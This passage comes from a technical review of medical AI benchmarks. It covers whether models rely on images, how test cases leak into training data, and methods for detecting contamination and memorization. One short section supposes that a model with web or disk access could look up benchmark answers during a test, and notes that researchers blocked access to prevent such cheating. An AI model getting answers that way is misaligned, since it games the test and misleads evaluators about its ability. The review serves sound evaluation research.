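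The team also replaced one distractor with "Unknown", which the models could have chosen when the image was missing. Instead, GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose to 42.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also improved, while o3 did slightly worse. We would expect a gain of about this size if the models ignored "Unknown" and chose among the other four options. If GPT-5's wrong answers were spread evenly, removing one distractor would raise its score to about 45%. The team instructed the models to reply only with an option, which may have discouraged them from expressing uncertainty.

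#### Swapping the image

In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues took 40 cases with a distinctive image and replaced the image with one that matched a wrong answer choice, making that choice correct. They left the text unchanged. Scores fell from 83.33% to 51.67% for GPT-5, from 80.83% to 47.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 76.67% to 52.50% for o3 and from 71.67% to 37.50% for o4-mini. GPT-4o, which had scored only 36.67% on the original images, rose to 41.67%.

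The team concludes that models rely on learned links between particular images and answers. But the team found the new images through a web search, and these may have been harder to read than the ones the journal's editors chose, which could also explain the errors. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing which wrong answers the models gave, because a model that remembers the case should stick to the original answer, while one that misreads the new image could choose any answer.

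The study prints 45 answers from five models to three cases, each with three swapped images. By my count, the models gave the right answer 18 times, repeated the original answer 12 times and did neither 15 times.

If errors had fallen evenly on the four wrong options, about 7 of the 27 would have repeated the original answer, so that answer was somewhat overrepresented. But most of the errors seem to come from trouble reading the new image. Three cases picked as illustrations aren't enough to establish the cause, so a benchmark builder who runs this test should report the same breakdown for every case.

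### Why models beat chance without the image

There are several possible explanations, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | Shuffled options | All distractors replaced | Cases published after the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some diseases are the answer more often than others | No change | Stays above chance | Stays above chance |
| The options hint at the answer | No change | Falls to chance | Stays above chance |
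| The model remembers the case | Falls if it learned the letter | Falls if it recognised the case by its options | Falls to chance |
| GPT-5's result on the 175 cases | Fell from 37.7% to 32.0% | Fell to 20.0% | Not tested |

Disease frequency alone is a poor explanation for the models' correct answers without the image. In one case, the options include diverticulosis, which is very common in older people, and pneumatosis cystoides coli, a rare condition with gas-filled cysts in the bowel wall. Four of five models correctly chose the rare condition without seeing the image. A model could have learned that quizzes favour rare diseases with striking images, but that preference should have still helped after the distractors changed, at least if most of the replacements had also been wrong answers in their original cases.

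Hints in the answer options are a better explanation. Question writers choose distractors that resemble the right answer, so the right answer often has more in common with the other options than any distractor does. Replacing the distractors removes this pattern, but it also removes the set of five diseases that a model could use to recognise a case from its training data. The question alone wouldn't identify the case, since "What is the diagnosis?" could belong to hundreds of them. The test therefore can't show whether a model relied on hints or on memory.

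A builder could separate the effects of hints and memory by having doctors write new distractors that resemble the right answer as closely as the old ones did. If accuracy without the image stays above chance, hints are probably responsible, and if it falls to chance, memory is more likely. Cases published after the model's training cutoff would provide a second check.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mirage* that a model can score well without the images even if it hasn't memorized the test cases. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out set, it beat the leading image models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its base model was released a year before the questions, so it is unlikely to have seen the test answers. However, it was trained on more than 570,000 similar questions, far more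 than the Image Challenge could supply. The experiment shows that a model can score well by using patterns in how people or programs write questions, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 did so.

### Choosing cases that need the image

The simplest filter is to keep only cases without a vignette. Buckley, Conci and colleagues found 230 of these among their 1,021. Anyone can apply this rule, and it doesn't depend on which models a builder tests. But it leaves the hints in the answer options and makes the test small. At 70% accuracy, 230 cases give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The filter also removes the patient's history, which a doctor would normally have when looking at a rash or a scan.

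Clinicians can instead mark which cases need the image, as they did for the 175 cases in the Microsoft study. This can keep cases where the history is useful but not sufficient. However, clinicians can only judge whether a doctor could answer from the text. Models may pick up on patterns that no doctor would notice, as GPT-5's text-only score of 37.71% on those cases suggests.

#### Removing what models answer without the image

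Asadi and colleagues propose a filter that uses the models themselves. They run every model without the images and delete any question that at least one of them gets right. They didn't test the Image Challenge, but they did apply the filter to the 2,000 image questions in MedXpertQA, which also have five options:

| Model | All 2,000, with image | All 2,000, without image | 514 remaining, with image |
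|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

The first two models score about the same on the full test, and both gain about 20 points from the images. Gemini 3 Pro gains 40 points, which suggests that it uses the images much better, though it may also have scored lower without them because it declined to answer more often.

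The filter deletes too many questions. Even if every question needed its image, each model would guess a fifth of them correctly, and three models guessing independently would remove 49% of the questions by luck. Deleting a question only when at least two of the three models get it right would cut that loss to about 10%. Like any difficulty filter, this filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. It keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer too, which makes the remaining set harder than a fair sample. The scores in the last column are useful for comparing these three models but not for measuring how well they read medical images.

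The wording of the prompt also affects the filter. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they compared. A builder who uses such a prompt will therefore miss some questions the model can answer without the image. It is better to leave the image out without mentioning it, as *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) did with Polish exam questions.

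#### Making the model ask for the image

Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), in *AgentClinic*, turned NEJM cases into simulated consultations. They sampled 120 of the 932 cases they had collected and removed the answer options. The model could put up to 20 questions or requests to a simulated patient and a program that supplied test results. In one version it had the image from the start, and in the other it had to ask for it:

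| Model | Image from the start | Image on request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0% | 6.1% |

Each model scored only about 2 points lower when it had to ask for information. With 120 cases, a difference that small could be due to chance for any one model, although all four scores fell. These scores are far below GPT-4o's 66.90% in the Microsoft study, which seems to be mostly because the models had to name the disease themselves. When GPT-4 was wrong, its answer was one of the quiz's original options 60% of the time, so the journal's wrong options are often mistakes that a model would make without seeing them.

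This format tests whether a model recognizes that it needs an image, but not whether it reads the image correctly. As with MediQ, the simulated patient often has little to say, because many Image Challenge cases have only a sentence or two of text.

#### Checking that the image changes the answer

Swapping the image is the most direct test of whether a model uses it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. If the original X-ray shows the finding and the new one doesn't, the right answer changes from yes to no. Four systems used the image to some extent, but still gave their original answer about half the time after such a swap. Another answered yes regardless of the image. A medical model given only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that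 had the X-rays.

Removing the answer options from the Image Challenge would probably help more than any of these filters. It would remove both the hints in the options and the recognisable set of five diseases, and nobody can name dermatomyositis from "What is the diagnosis?" alone. The builder would then need a validated judge for the free-text answers, and should still run every case without its image to find those whose text is enough, like the rash under ultraviolet light. Removing the options would not help if a model had already learned the image together with its published diagnosis.

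## How test cases get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A model can score well on these questions through memorization, recognizing or reproducing specific text from training without working out the diagnosis. MedQA is especially exposed because its questions have been public for years, and researchers have copied, rewritten and trained on them.

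### What can leak

The man with pain on urinating could turn up in training data in several forms:

| What the training data contain | Example | What the model could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The vignette alone | A web page that hides the answer | Familiar wording, but no answer |
| The vignette with its answer | A question-bank page that shows the answer key | The answer |
| A paraphrase | A clinical note about the same man, with the findings in a new order | The answer, in a form that a search for exact text can miss |
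| A discussion of the case | A student's post on why the answer isn't syphilis | The answer and the reasons for it, perhaps without the full vignette |

Knowing about chlamydia is different from having read the test case. Jin and colleagues quote a textbook passage that supports the answer: at least a third of men with a chlamydia infection of the urethra have no evident signs of inflammation there, but they generally have white cells in their urine. Medical students learn this too, and it helps with any patient, whereas having read that the man back from Cancun has chlamydia helps only with his case.

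Legitimate medical knowledge is harder to separate from leaked test cases when a disease is rare. If only a few dozen reports of a disease exist and a benchmark uses one of them, training on that report is a legitimate way for a model to learn about the disease, but it also leaks the test case.

Counts of leaked questions don't always show whether the answers leaked too. For Google's Med-PaLM 2, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) counted a question as overlapping if its whole text, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in the base model's training data. The search left out the answer options because their format and order vary between copies, so a question counted even if the training data never gave its answer.

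### From the exam websites to the training data

Jin and colleagues took their questions from public web pages, so a developer collecting text from the internet could have picked them up there. They then put the dataset in a public GitHub repository, where others can copy it. Shuffling the options in this version helps against a model that learned only the answer's letter from the original page, but not against one that learned the name of the disease.

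Research papers can leak questions too. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes its training text from PubMed abstracts and full articles. It points out that MedQA's questions come from exams, so this text does not include their source documents. But researchers often reprint questions as examples. The paper that introduced MedQA prints the chlamydia case with its answer, and *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), the paper on a medical model, prints another about a 17-year-old boy. This probably exposes only a small share of the questions.

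### Datasets that reuse the vignettes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim et al., 2025) tests whether models can find errors in clinical notes. Annotators took MedQA cases, removed the question and wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the text. In one case, a newborn has an injured collarbone, and the correct version says staff pinned his sleeve to his shirt to help the injury heal. The public part of the dataset has 3,360 such texts. About 55% contain an error, so training on the texts without their labels would expose a model to wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

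Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, used a script to do the same with MedQA and two other question sets, in order to test how thoroughly models search large collections. Their medical collection has 4,676 notes, including some MEDEC texts, and 96% of the notes contain the right answer, often in a sentence such as "The patient is diagnosed with [disease]." They kept only cases whose answer is a diagnosis, a cause or an organism, the kinds a diagnostic benchmark would use. They dropped 383 of their new notes because MEDEC already had the same case.

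A developer who deletes the MedQA files from a training set but leaves in either of these collections will still train on many MedQA cases. Searching for the vignettes works better than searching for the original queries, because both teams removed the queries but kept most of the vignettes' wording.

Cases rewritten as dialogues are harder to find. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks*, made 4,839 dialogues from MedQA to train Meerkat, a family of medical models. A dialogue can spread one vignette over many turns, which leaves fewer long stretches of matching text. Breaking a vignette into single facts, as MediQ does, has the same effect.

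### Training on the questions meant for training

Developers can train on MedQA's 10,178 training questions without contaminating the test set, but doing so teaches a model how these exams are written, including which details tend to matter and what the wrong options look like.

Kim and colleagues trained Meerkat on 9,308 MedQA questions for which GPT-4 had written correct step-by-step reasoning. They also had GPT-4 write 77,776 new questions from textbook passages, giving it three MedQA questions as examples each time. Across six small models, adding the written reasoning raised MedQA accuracy by an average of 7.5 points over training on the answers alone, and adding the textbook questions raised it by another 5.1 points. The gain probably reflects both better medical reasoning and familiarity with the exam, but the experiment can't separate them. A model trained on the textbook questions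 can also pick up MedQA's style even if its training data contains no MedQA questions.

Training a model on one benchmark's training questions can contaminate another benchmark's test set. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) checked the training data of their own medical models and found that MedQA training questions appear in MedXpertQA's test set. In all, 17 of MedXpertQA's 2,450 test questions matched the models' training data.

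### Near-duplicates across the split

Jin and colleagues removed duplicates before splitting MedQA at random. Two questions about almost the same patient could still remain if they differed in the patient's age or the final query, and one could then end up in the training set and the other in the test set. *MedMCQA* (2022) describes a more careful approach for the Indian exam collection. The team put each exam entirely in one split, and kept a question out of the development and test sets if its text was more than 90% similar to another question's.

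There seems to be no published count of near-duplicates between MedQA's own training and test sets. The closest figures come from two teams that compared the 1,273 test questions with larger bodies of training data:

| Team | Training data | What counted as a match | Test questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024), in *Med42* | A mix that includes 11,290 MedQA questions | Similar meaning, scored by a language model | 73 (5.7%) |
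| Vitabile and colleagues | Machine-written material, based partly on public training questions | Matching text | 3 (0.24%) |

The first figure is probably too high as an estimate of repeated patients, because many of the matches were different questions about similar diseases. The second figure would exclude reworded copies. When Christophe and colleagues removed the 73 flagged questions, their main model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 61.0%, so the model had answered roughly 70% of them correctly. Near-duplicates may have helped, but they hardly changed the overall score.

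*MEDITRON-70B* used a filter that removed a training question if 80% of its eight-word sequences also appeared in the test questions. The paper lists 11,450 training questions, exactly as many as MedQA's training and development sets combined, so either the filter removed nothing or the paper counted the questions before filtering.

Even an official split can have exact copies of test questions in its training data. Wu, Yu and Rus (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection*, found that 4 of the 125 test questions in MedExpQA, another exam collection, also appeared in their training pool. All 36 training sets they selected from the pool included at least one of the four. They couldn't run the same check on the training data for MedGemma, the Google model they started from, because Google names the benchmarks whose training questions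 it used but hasn't published a list of the individual questions.

### What models retain after fine-tuning

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications*, measured how much models memorized from further pretraining on medical texts, from fine-tuning on the MedQA and MedMCQA training questions, and from fine-tuning on 10,000 patient records from Yale's hospitals. For the question sets, they removed answer options and checked whether the model could supply them.

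They report that fine-tuned models regenerated 14% to 21% of the removed options. Their detailed results vary more than that, and models without this fine-tuning also regenerated some options:

| Fine-tuned model | MedQA, baseline | MedQA, fine-tuned | MedMCQA, baseline | MedMCQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | 5.30% | 7.30% | 12.44% | 13.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.45% | 9.35% | 14.22% | 20.99% |
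| Med-Llama-3-8B | 6.45% | 15.02% | 14.22% | 18.10% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.15% | 18.76% | 11.27% | 16.50% |

Supplying a missing option doesn't prove memorization, because someone who sees three common sleeping drugs may guess the fourth. The first LLaMA model is a useful comparison because its fine-tuning data are public and don't include MedQA or MedMCQA. It regenerated 2.80% of the options on MedQA and 6.04% on MedMCQA. The 14.15% for gpt-oss-20B before fine-tuning could mean that it guesses better or that it had already seen MedQA.

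The study therefore shows that models fine-tuned on a question set retain some details that have no medical value, such as the exact wrong options. The models were trained on these questions, so the result doesn't show how much of MedQA's test set a general model such as GPT-6.1 Sol has memorized, or how much that raises its score. Fine-tuning also helped the models answer new questions. Meditron-7B's accuracy on the MedQA test set, for example, rose from 27.02%, barely above chance, to 47.13%.

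A model seems to memorize more questions when it trains on them more heavily. Given 50 tokens of a MedQA question, the published version of PMC-LLaMA-13B reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 18.2% of cases. A version that Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned themselves did so in only 3.0%. They suggest that the original developers had trained the model for too long. Later training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorized. After fine-tuning, Meditron-7B retained up to 87% of the passages it had memorized in pretraining.

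### MediQ's inherited exposure

MediQ withholds most of the vignette, but this only works if the model doesn't already know the case. A model that recognised a case from its opening line could fill in the missing facts from memory and answer without asking anything, which would make it look like an unusually efficient interviewer. This is an inference from how MediQ works, as no published test seems to have checked for it.

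MediQ's cases may be more likely to end up in training data than MedQA's test set. Its 1,272 exam cases come from MedQA's development set, which developers can add to their training data if they only plan to report test scores. *MEDITRON-70B* reports 11,450 training questions, the same number as MedQA's training and development sets combined. Christophe and colleagues used 11,290, which is 1,112 more than the training set contains, so they probably included most of the development set. Both teams' models have probably trained on MediQ cases and their answers, so either would be a poor choice for a MediQ evaluation.

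The memorization study roughly indicates how often a model could fill in a vignette word for word. Most of the fine-tuned models continued a MedQA question for 30 tokens in only about 3% to 4% of cases, little more often than their baselines. But a model can remember a diagnosis without remembering the text. MediQ also shows the query and the options, which make a case easier to recognise. Still, a correct answer after few questions doesn't prove that the model remembered the case, because GPT-5 named a rare brain inflammation from the opening words of a CPC that appeared after its training cutoff.

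### Journal cases and hospital records

Journals usually publish cases, including CPCs and the Image Challenge, with their answers. Teaching sites and social media posts may then paraphrase them. Many case reports are also in PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles that developers use as training text. The Fisher-guided study removed any text that shared a run of 13 words with its test questions. A developer can do this only for benchmarks it knows about and can read, so this method doesn't protect a private benchmark made from public case reports.

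Models seem to memorize little of these articles word for word. After further pretraining on PubMed Central, Meditron-7B reproduced a 30-token passage in 0.25% of tests, compared with 0.18% for Llama 2, the model it was built from. But a model would only need to connect a few striking findings with a disease to answer a benchmark question.

Restricted hospital records can also end up in training data, because registered researchers may use them to build models. Me-LLaMA-13B was trained on notes from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database used for EDBench-CP and EarlyDx. It reproduced a 30-token passage in 15.32% of tests, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2. Some of these matches may be standard phrases that recur in many notes. Even so, anyone who tests a medical model on MIMIC cases should first check whether it was trained on MIMIC.

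### Looking up answers during the test

A model with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. Searching for a distinctive sentence from a MedQA vignette could lead to the question bank, a copy of the dataset or a paper that reprints the case. The best Med-Gemini model could search the web during its MedQA test, and readers can't tell from its score alone whether any search returned the answer to a test question.

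No one seems to have published a case of a model looking up a MedQA answer in this way, but researchers already guard against it. Zhang and colleagues blocked internet access during their tests to prevent cheating. They also hid other repositories on the same computer, since a model could just as easily use an answer file on the disk.

Blocking the web also removes a tool that doctors use. A builder who wants to allow searches can instead log every page the model opens and check those pages for the test case. Blocking only the benchmark's own website isn't enough, because the same case may also appear in a dialogue dataset, a student's forum post or MEDEC.

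## Testing whether a model has seen the cases before

Developers can search their own training data for the test cases. Everyone else has to infer exposure from the probabilities the model gives to words, the text it writes, or just the difference between its scores on older and newer cases. The less access testers have, the more explanations other than exposure there are for a positive result.

Finding a test case in the training data doesn't prove that the model's score is too high. The model may have retained nothing from the case, or it may have memorized a case that it could have diagnosed correctly anyway.

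### Searching the training data

Google's team searched Med-PaLM 2's training data for whole MedQA test questions or 512 consecutive characters from them, and found matches for 12 of the 1,273 questions (0.9%), according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. The model got 11 of those 12 right (91.7%), compared with 85.3% of the others. With so few matches, the difference could easily be chance. Even if the model had answered all 11 from memory alone, they would have added less than one percentage point to its score.

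The same rule flagged 21.4% of the MedMCQA questions, about twenty times the rate for MedQA, but the two rates are not directly comparable as measures of leakage. Many MedMCQA questions are a single short sentence, which could appear on a page unrelated to the exam, while the rule usually flags a MedQA question only if most of its text matches. Med-PaLM 2 scored 4.6 points higher on the flagged MedMCQA questions than on the rest, the only clear difference among the nine question sets in the analysis. The model may have memorized the flagged questions, but short questions that appear on many websites may also be easier.

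When the team lowered the limit from 512 to 120 characters, the share of flagged MedQA questions rose from 0.9% to 11.15%, or about 142 questions. Some of the extra matches may be edited copies, and others may share only stock phrases common in exam vignettes. Accuracy still differed little between flagged and unflagged questions.

The 512-character rule misses even lightly edited copies. Suppose a website reprints a 700-character vignette but changes one digit in the middle. That leaves two matching stretches of about 350 characters, and neither is long enough to count.

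*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching internet-scale text, uses a more gradual measure. The program takes a 50-character piece starting at each word of the question and calculates the share that appear in the searched text. A question is "clean" below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% to 80%, and "dirty" from 80% up. The 700-character vignette would give about 108 pieces, and the changed digit would alter only about eight of them. About 92% would still match, so the copy would count as dirty.

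Both rules miss a proper paraphrase. If someone changes a word every 40 characters, no 50-character piece of the original remains, although any doctor would recognise that the two texts describe the same patient.

Searching by meaning can catch paraphrases, but someone has to check the matches. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a paper on a medical model, scored the similarity in meaning between the model's fine-tuning data and the test questions of several benchmarks. It found 12 pairs above its limit, but eight shared only generic wording, such as the opening "A 45-year-old male presents with". Removing the other four from the training data didn't change the results.

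The same problem arises with medical images. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched 1.85 million figures from medical articles for near-copies of benchmark images. In SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, one image-comparison model flagged 19.8% of the images and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. When the team inspected the 20 images flagged under the strictest criteria, nearly all the matches were the same type of scan from the same angle but of different patients, and at most one might have been a real copy.

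A search can also miss test cases when it covers only part of the training data. *MedAgent-R1* reports a 0.12% overlap between MedQA's test questions and the model's fine-tuning data, based on eight-word sequences. (This is presumably a share of sequences, since 0.12% of 1,273 questions would be about one and a half questions.) The check did not cover the base model's pretraining data, where MedQA is more likely to appear.

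A long match therefore proves that the wording was in the training data, but not that the answer was there too or that the model memorized either. A search that finds no match rules out only copies that the search rule could detect in the data searched.

### Using the probabilities of words

With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, testers can see the probability the model gives to each token. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities, but so does any predictable text. Tests based on these probabilities therefore need something to compare the benchmark with.

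One comparison uses the order of the questions. If a model has never read the benchmark file, it should find the questions about equally likely in any order. If it has read the file, it may find the published order more likely. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 random ones and calculated

*p* = (1 + number of random orders at least as likely as the published one) / 10,001.

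A small *p* means that few random orders scored as well as the published order. For Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images, *p* was 0.0005 on SLAKE, so only about four of the 10,000 random orders scored as well.

The order test can also give a false alarm. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue slides, the test gave *p* = 0.002 for LLaVA-OneVision, but it also gave *p* = 0.0016 for BLIP-2, an older model with no medical training. PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, so even a model that has never seen the dataset would probably assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Without BLIP-2 as a control, the team would have reported contamination.

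The result for OmniMedVQA, another set of medical image questions, is more convincing. On 4,999 questions from a public copy, the published order stood out for all five models being tested, but not for BLIP-2, which came out before the benchmark and so can't have seen it.

Another test, Min-K%++, scores each question separately. It measures how unlikely each token is relative to the model's other predictions at that point, then averages the scores of the 20% least likely tokens. If a model has memorized a text, it should give even these tokens a higher probability. Xu and colleagues compared each model's scores with those of the others, and several models' scores suggested unusual familiarity with parts of SLAKE. BLIP-2 then showed the same pattern, so they advise against using this comparison without an outside control.

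Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked three methods of this kind on models whose training data they knew, at least in part. Across 335 trials, the methods gave the right verdict in 201 (60%). In 32 of the trials for each method, the researchers used only 2,000 texts per set, about as many as a benchmark has:

| Method | What it compares | Right verdicts |
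|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspect texts with similar texts that the model has certainly not seen | 28 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Predictions with and without another text from the same set placed first | 16 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect texts with machine-written imitations | 12 of 32 |

The first method did well because the two sets of texts were alike. When the sets differ, for instance in difficulty, that difference can produce a false positive. CoDeC reported contamination in all 32 trials, so it was correct only in those where the model had trained on the texts.

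CoDeC's failure matters for MedQA because developers may legitimately train on its 10,178 training questions. The random split makes the training and test questions very similar, so a method that can't tell them apart will flag any model trained on the permitted questions as contaminated. Zarzecki and colleagues also tried the methods on medical models, including MedGemma and Meerkat, and got less stable results than on general models.

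A positive result from these tests is persuasive only if a control model tests negative. A negative result is weak evidence that the model has not seen the cases, especially for a benchmark of a few hundred cases.

### Completing a half-finished question

Many closed models don't reveal token probabilities, so outsiders have to work with the text they write. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, gave GPT-4 the first half of each question and let it write as many tokens as the second half contained. They compared its text with the real second half using

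similarity = 2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. If each text has 200 characters and 180 match, the similarity is 360/400, or 0.90. The team required at least 0.95 for a near-exact match, so this pair would fall short. It would need 190 matching characters.

GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading-comprehension test, with 99% overlap in 17% of attempts. The overlap never reached 50% on official practice material for the USMLE. Nori, King and colleagues say their detector has high precision and unknown recall, so a match is strong evidence of memorization, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model never saw the text.

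They also argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on the official questions, because these were behind a paywall. That holds for the 2,173 self-assessment questions they bought, but the other 376 came from PDF files on the exam's public website. GPT-4 may have trained on those without being able to reproduce them. It scored almost the same on both sets, 86.65% on the paid questions and 86.70% on the free ones, so having questions freely available doesn't seem to have raised its score much. The comparison is rough, because the sets may differ in difficulty. The earlier GPT-3.5 scored about five points higher on the free questions.

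These results are from 2023, and the study reports no completion results for MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test on twelve current models in 2026, using 180 questions, 70 of them from MedQA. They asked each model to finish a question under two prompts. One named the dataset and asked for its exact wording, and the other said only that it was a medical exam question. If a model had memorized the dataset under its name, the first prompt should have helped it finish the question.

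Including the dataset's name made almost no difference. The mean ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, was 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. Near-verbatim completions were rare, at 10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without, a difference that could be chance. There is therefore little sign that current models can reproduce these benchmarks word for word, though a sample of 70 questions could miss a small group of memorized ones.

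Completion-test scores are easier to interpret with a baseline, the score expected from a model that has never seen the text. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models a completion test on 2,116 Chinese medical texts built from a company's unpublished material, and ROUGE-L stayed below 14.4 out of 100 for all of them. That is lower than the 22.4 for exam questions, but the languages and kinds of text differ, and exam questions follow fixed patterns that a model can imitate. New exam questions in the same style would be a better baseline.

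He and colleagues had also used language models to paraphrase their texts before the test, so a model that had memorized an original would still have failed to reproduce the reworded version. The low scores are consistent with the texts being unseen, but most of the evidence that they were new is that nobody had published them.

A model that can't write out a text may still recognise it. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* tested for this with a quiz in which a model has to pick the original question from among paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results suggested negligible contamination in the models checked, one from each family. But the quiz may have underestimated contamination. Its standard instructions name the dataset and split the question comes from, and that cue may have helped the models less here because these Polish exam questions don't belong to an established,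 named benchmark. The quiz can also overestimate contamination if a model picks out the original simply because the paraphrases read less naturally.

When a model is given the first half of a long vignette and reproduces the rest almost perfectly, including laboratory values that nobody could guess, memorization is practically the only explanation. Testers should therefore cut each question so that the second half contains such details, because many models could supply a stock line like "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" without having seen the case. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that the case is new to the model, which may still remember the diagnosis.

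### Rebuilding a question from its options

In another test, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the model only the four options from a multiple-choice question and a note on the type of exam, and asked it to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge model from their experiment without answer options, decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original.

Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. GPT-5.6 Luna rebuilt 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, rebuilt 9.3%. Models that rebuilt more questions also tended to answer more of them correctly, with a linear correlation of 0.87.

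These results may not show large-scale memorization, because a case could count as "rebuilt" with little of its original wording. Accepted versions contained on average only 18.5% of the original's words, with rare words counting for more, compared with 10.9% for rejected versions. A model could pass by naming the right topic without recalling anything about the patient.

Nananukul and Kejriwal warn that a model may infer a question from distinctive options. In MediQ's example about the woman who can't sleep, the four drugs listed as options are enough to suggest a question about treating insomnia. The options in the chlamydia case, which include lupus and tuberculosis, reveal much less about the question. If a model could reconstruct the trip to Cancun from those options, that would be hard to explain unless it had seen the case before.

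To find out which was happening, the researchers took a sample of 120 accepted reconstructions and had two runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare them with the originals. Both runs rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems, because the instructions for the reconstructions had asked for the shortest possible question and no invented patient details. A model that had memorized the case might well have left its distinctive details out.

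#### The control with newly written questions

The study also includes a control with newly written questions, which tests the judge rather than the models. For 120 benchmark questions, a model from outside the study wrote a full paraphrase, a short version, and a short question about a different fact. The judge accepted 119 of the 120 paraphrases as the same question. It also rejected all 156 pairs in which the researchers deliberately matched a reconstruction with the wrong set of options. On a larger set that included harder pairs, it agreed with other raters 93.3% of the time. So the judge seems fairly reliable at recognising a match.

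A rate of 26.8% is hard to interpret because there was no control using new questions that the models can't have seen. Doctors could write 200 questions with plausible options, and the models could try to rebuild each question from its options alone. If a model rebuilt 25% of the new questions and 27% of the old ones, inference would explain nearly all its success. If it rebuilt only 5% of the new ones, memory would become a much better explanation.

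#### Accuracy on rebuilt questions

With answer options, the twelve models averaged 88.4% on questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. When the researchers withheld the options, the averages fell to 62.9% and 48.4%, and the gap grew to 14.5 points.

This doesn't show that memory matters twice as much without options, because accuracy on rebuilt questions with options was already close to the maximum, which left less room for a gap. Comparing odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) avoids this problem. The odds of a right answer were about 1.8 times as high for rebuilt questions in both formats.

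Easy questions could also explain the gap, because a question on a well-known topic is easier both to answer and to rebuild from its options. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked this by comparing different models on the same question. Models that had rebuilt the question were no more likely to answer it correctly than models that hadn't, which suggests that the gap comes mainly from differences between questions rather than from memory.

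Most correct answers fell on questions that the models couldn't rebuild, mainly because there were far more of those questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus failed to rebuild 73.2% of the questions and answered 88.0% of these correctly, or 64.4% of all questions. It rebuilt the other 26.8% and answered 94.0% of them correctly, or 25.2% of all questions. Each of the twelve models correctly answered between 55.9% and 71.0% of all questions without rebuilding them.

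Qwen's overall score would have been only 1.6 points lower if it had done no better on the questions it rebuilt than on the others. The familiarity this test measures is therefore unlikely to account for most of the score. Qwen may still have seen the other questions in training, since a model may remember a vignette and its diagnosis without being able to rebuild the question from its four options.

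Comparing larger and smaller models gives some further evidence against a large effect. For each of the six companies, the researchers looked at questions that only the larger model answered correctly. On average, the larger models rebuilt these questions 6.5 points less often than other questions. If their advantage had come from remembering more of the benchmark, the opposite would have been more likely.

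### Comparing cases from before and after the cutoff

The easiest test to run compares a model's accuracy on cases from before its training cutoff with its accuracy on later cases, which can't have been in its training data. Testers need only the model's answers, its cutoff date and the date each case first appeared.

Suppose a model gets 90% of 200 earlier cases right and 80% of 200 later ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

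√(*A*₁(1 − *A*₁)/*n*₁ + *A*₂(1 − *A*₂)/*n*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two accuracies and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of cases. Here it is √(0.09/200 + 0.16/200), or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 10-point difference, so it runs from about 3 to 17 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop, but its true size is very uncertain.

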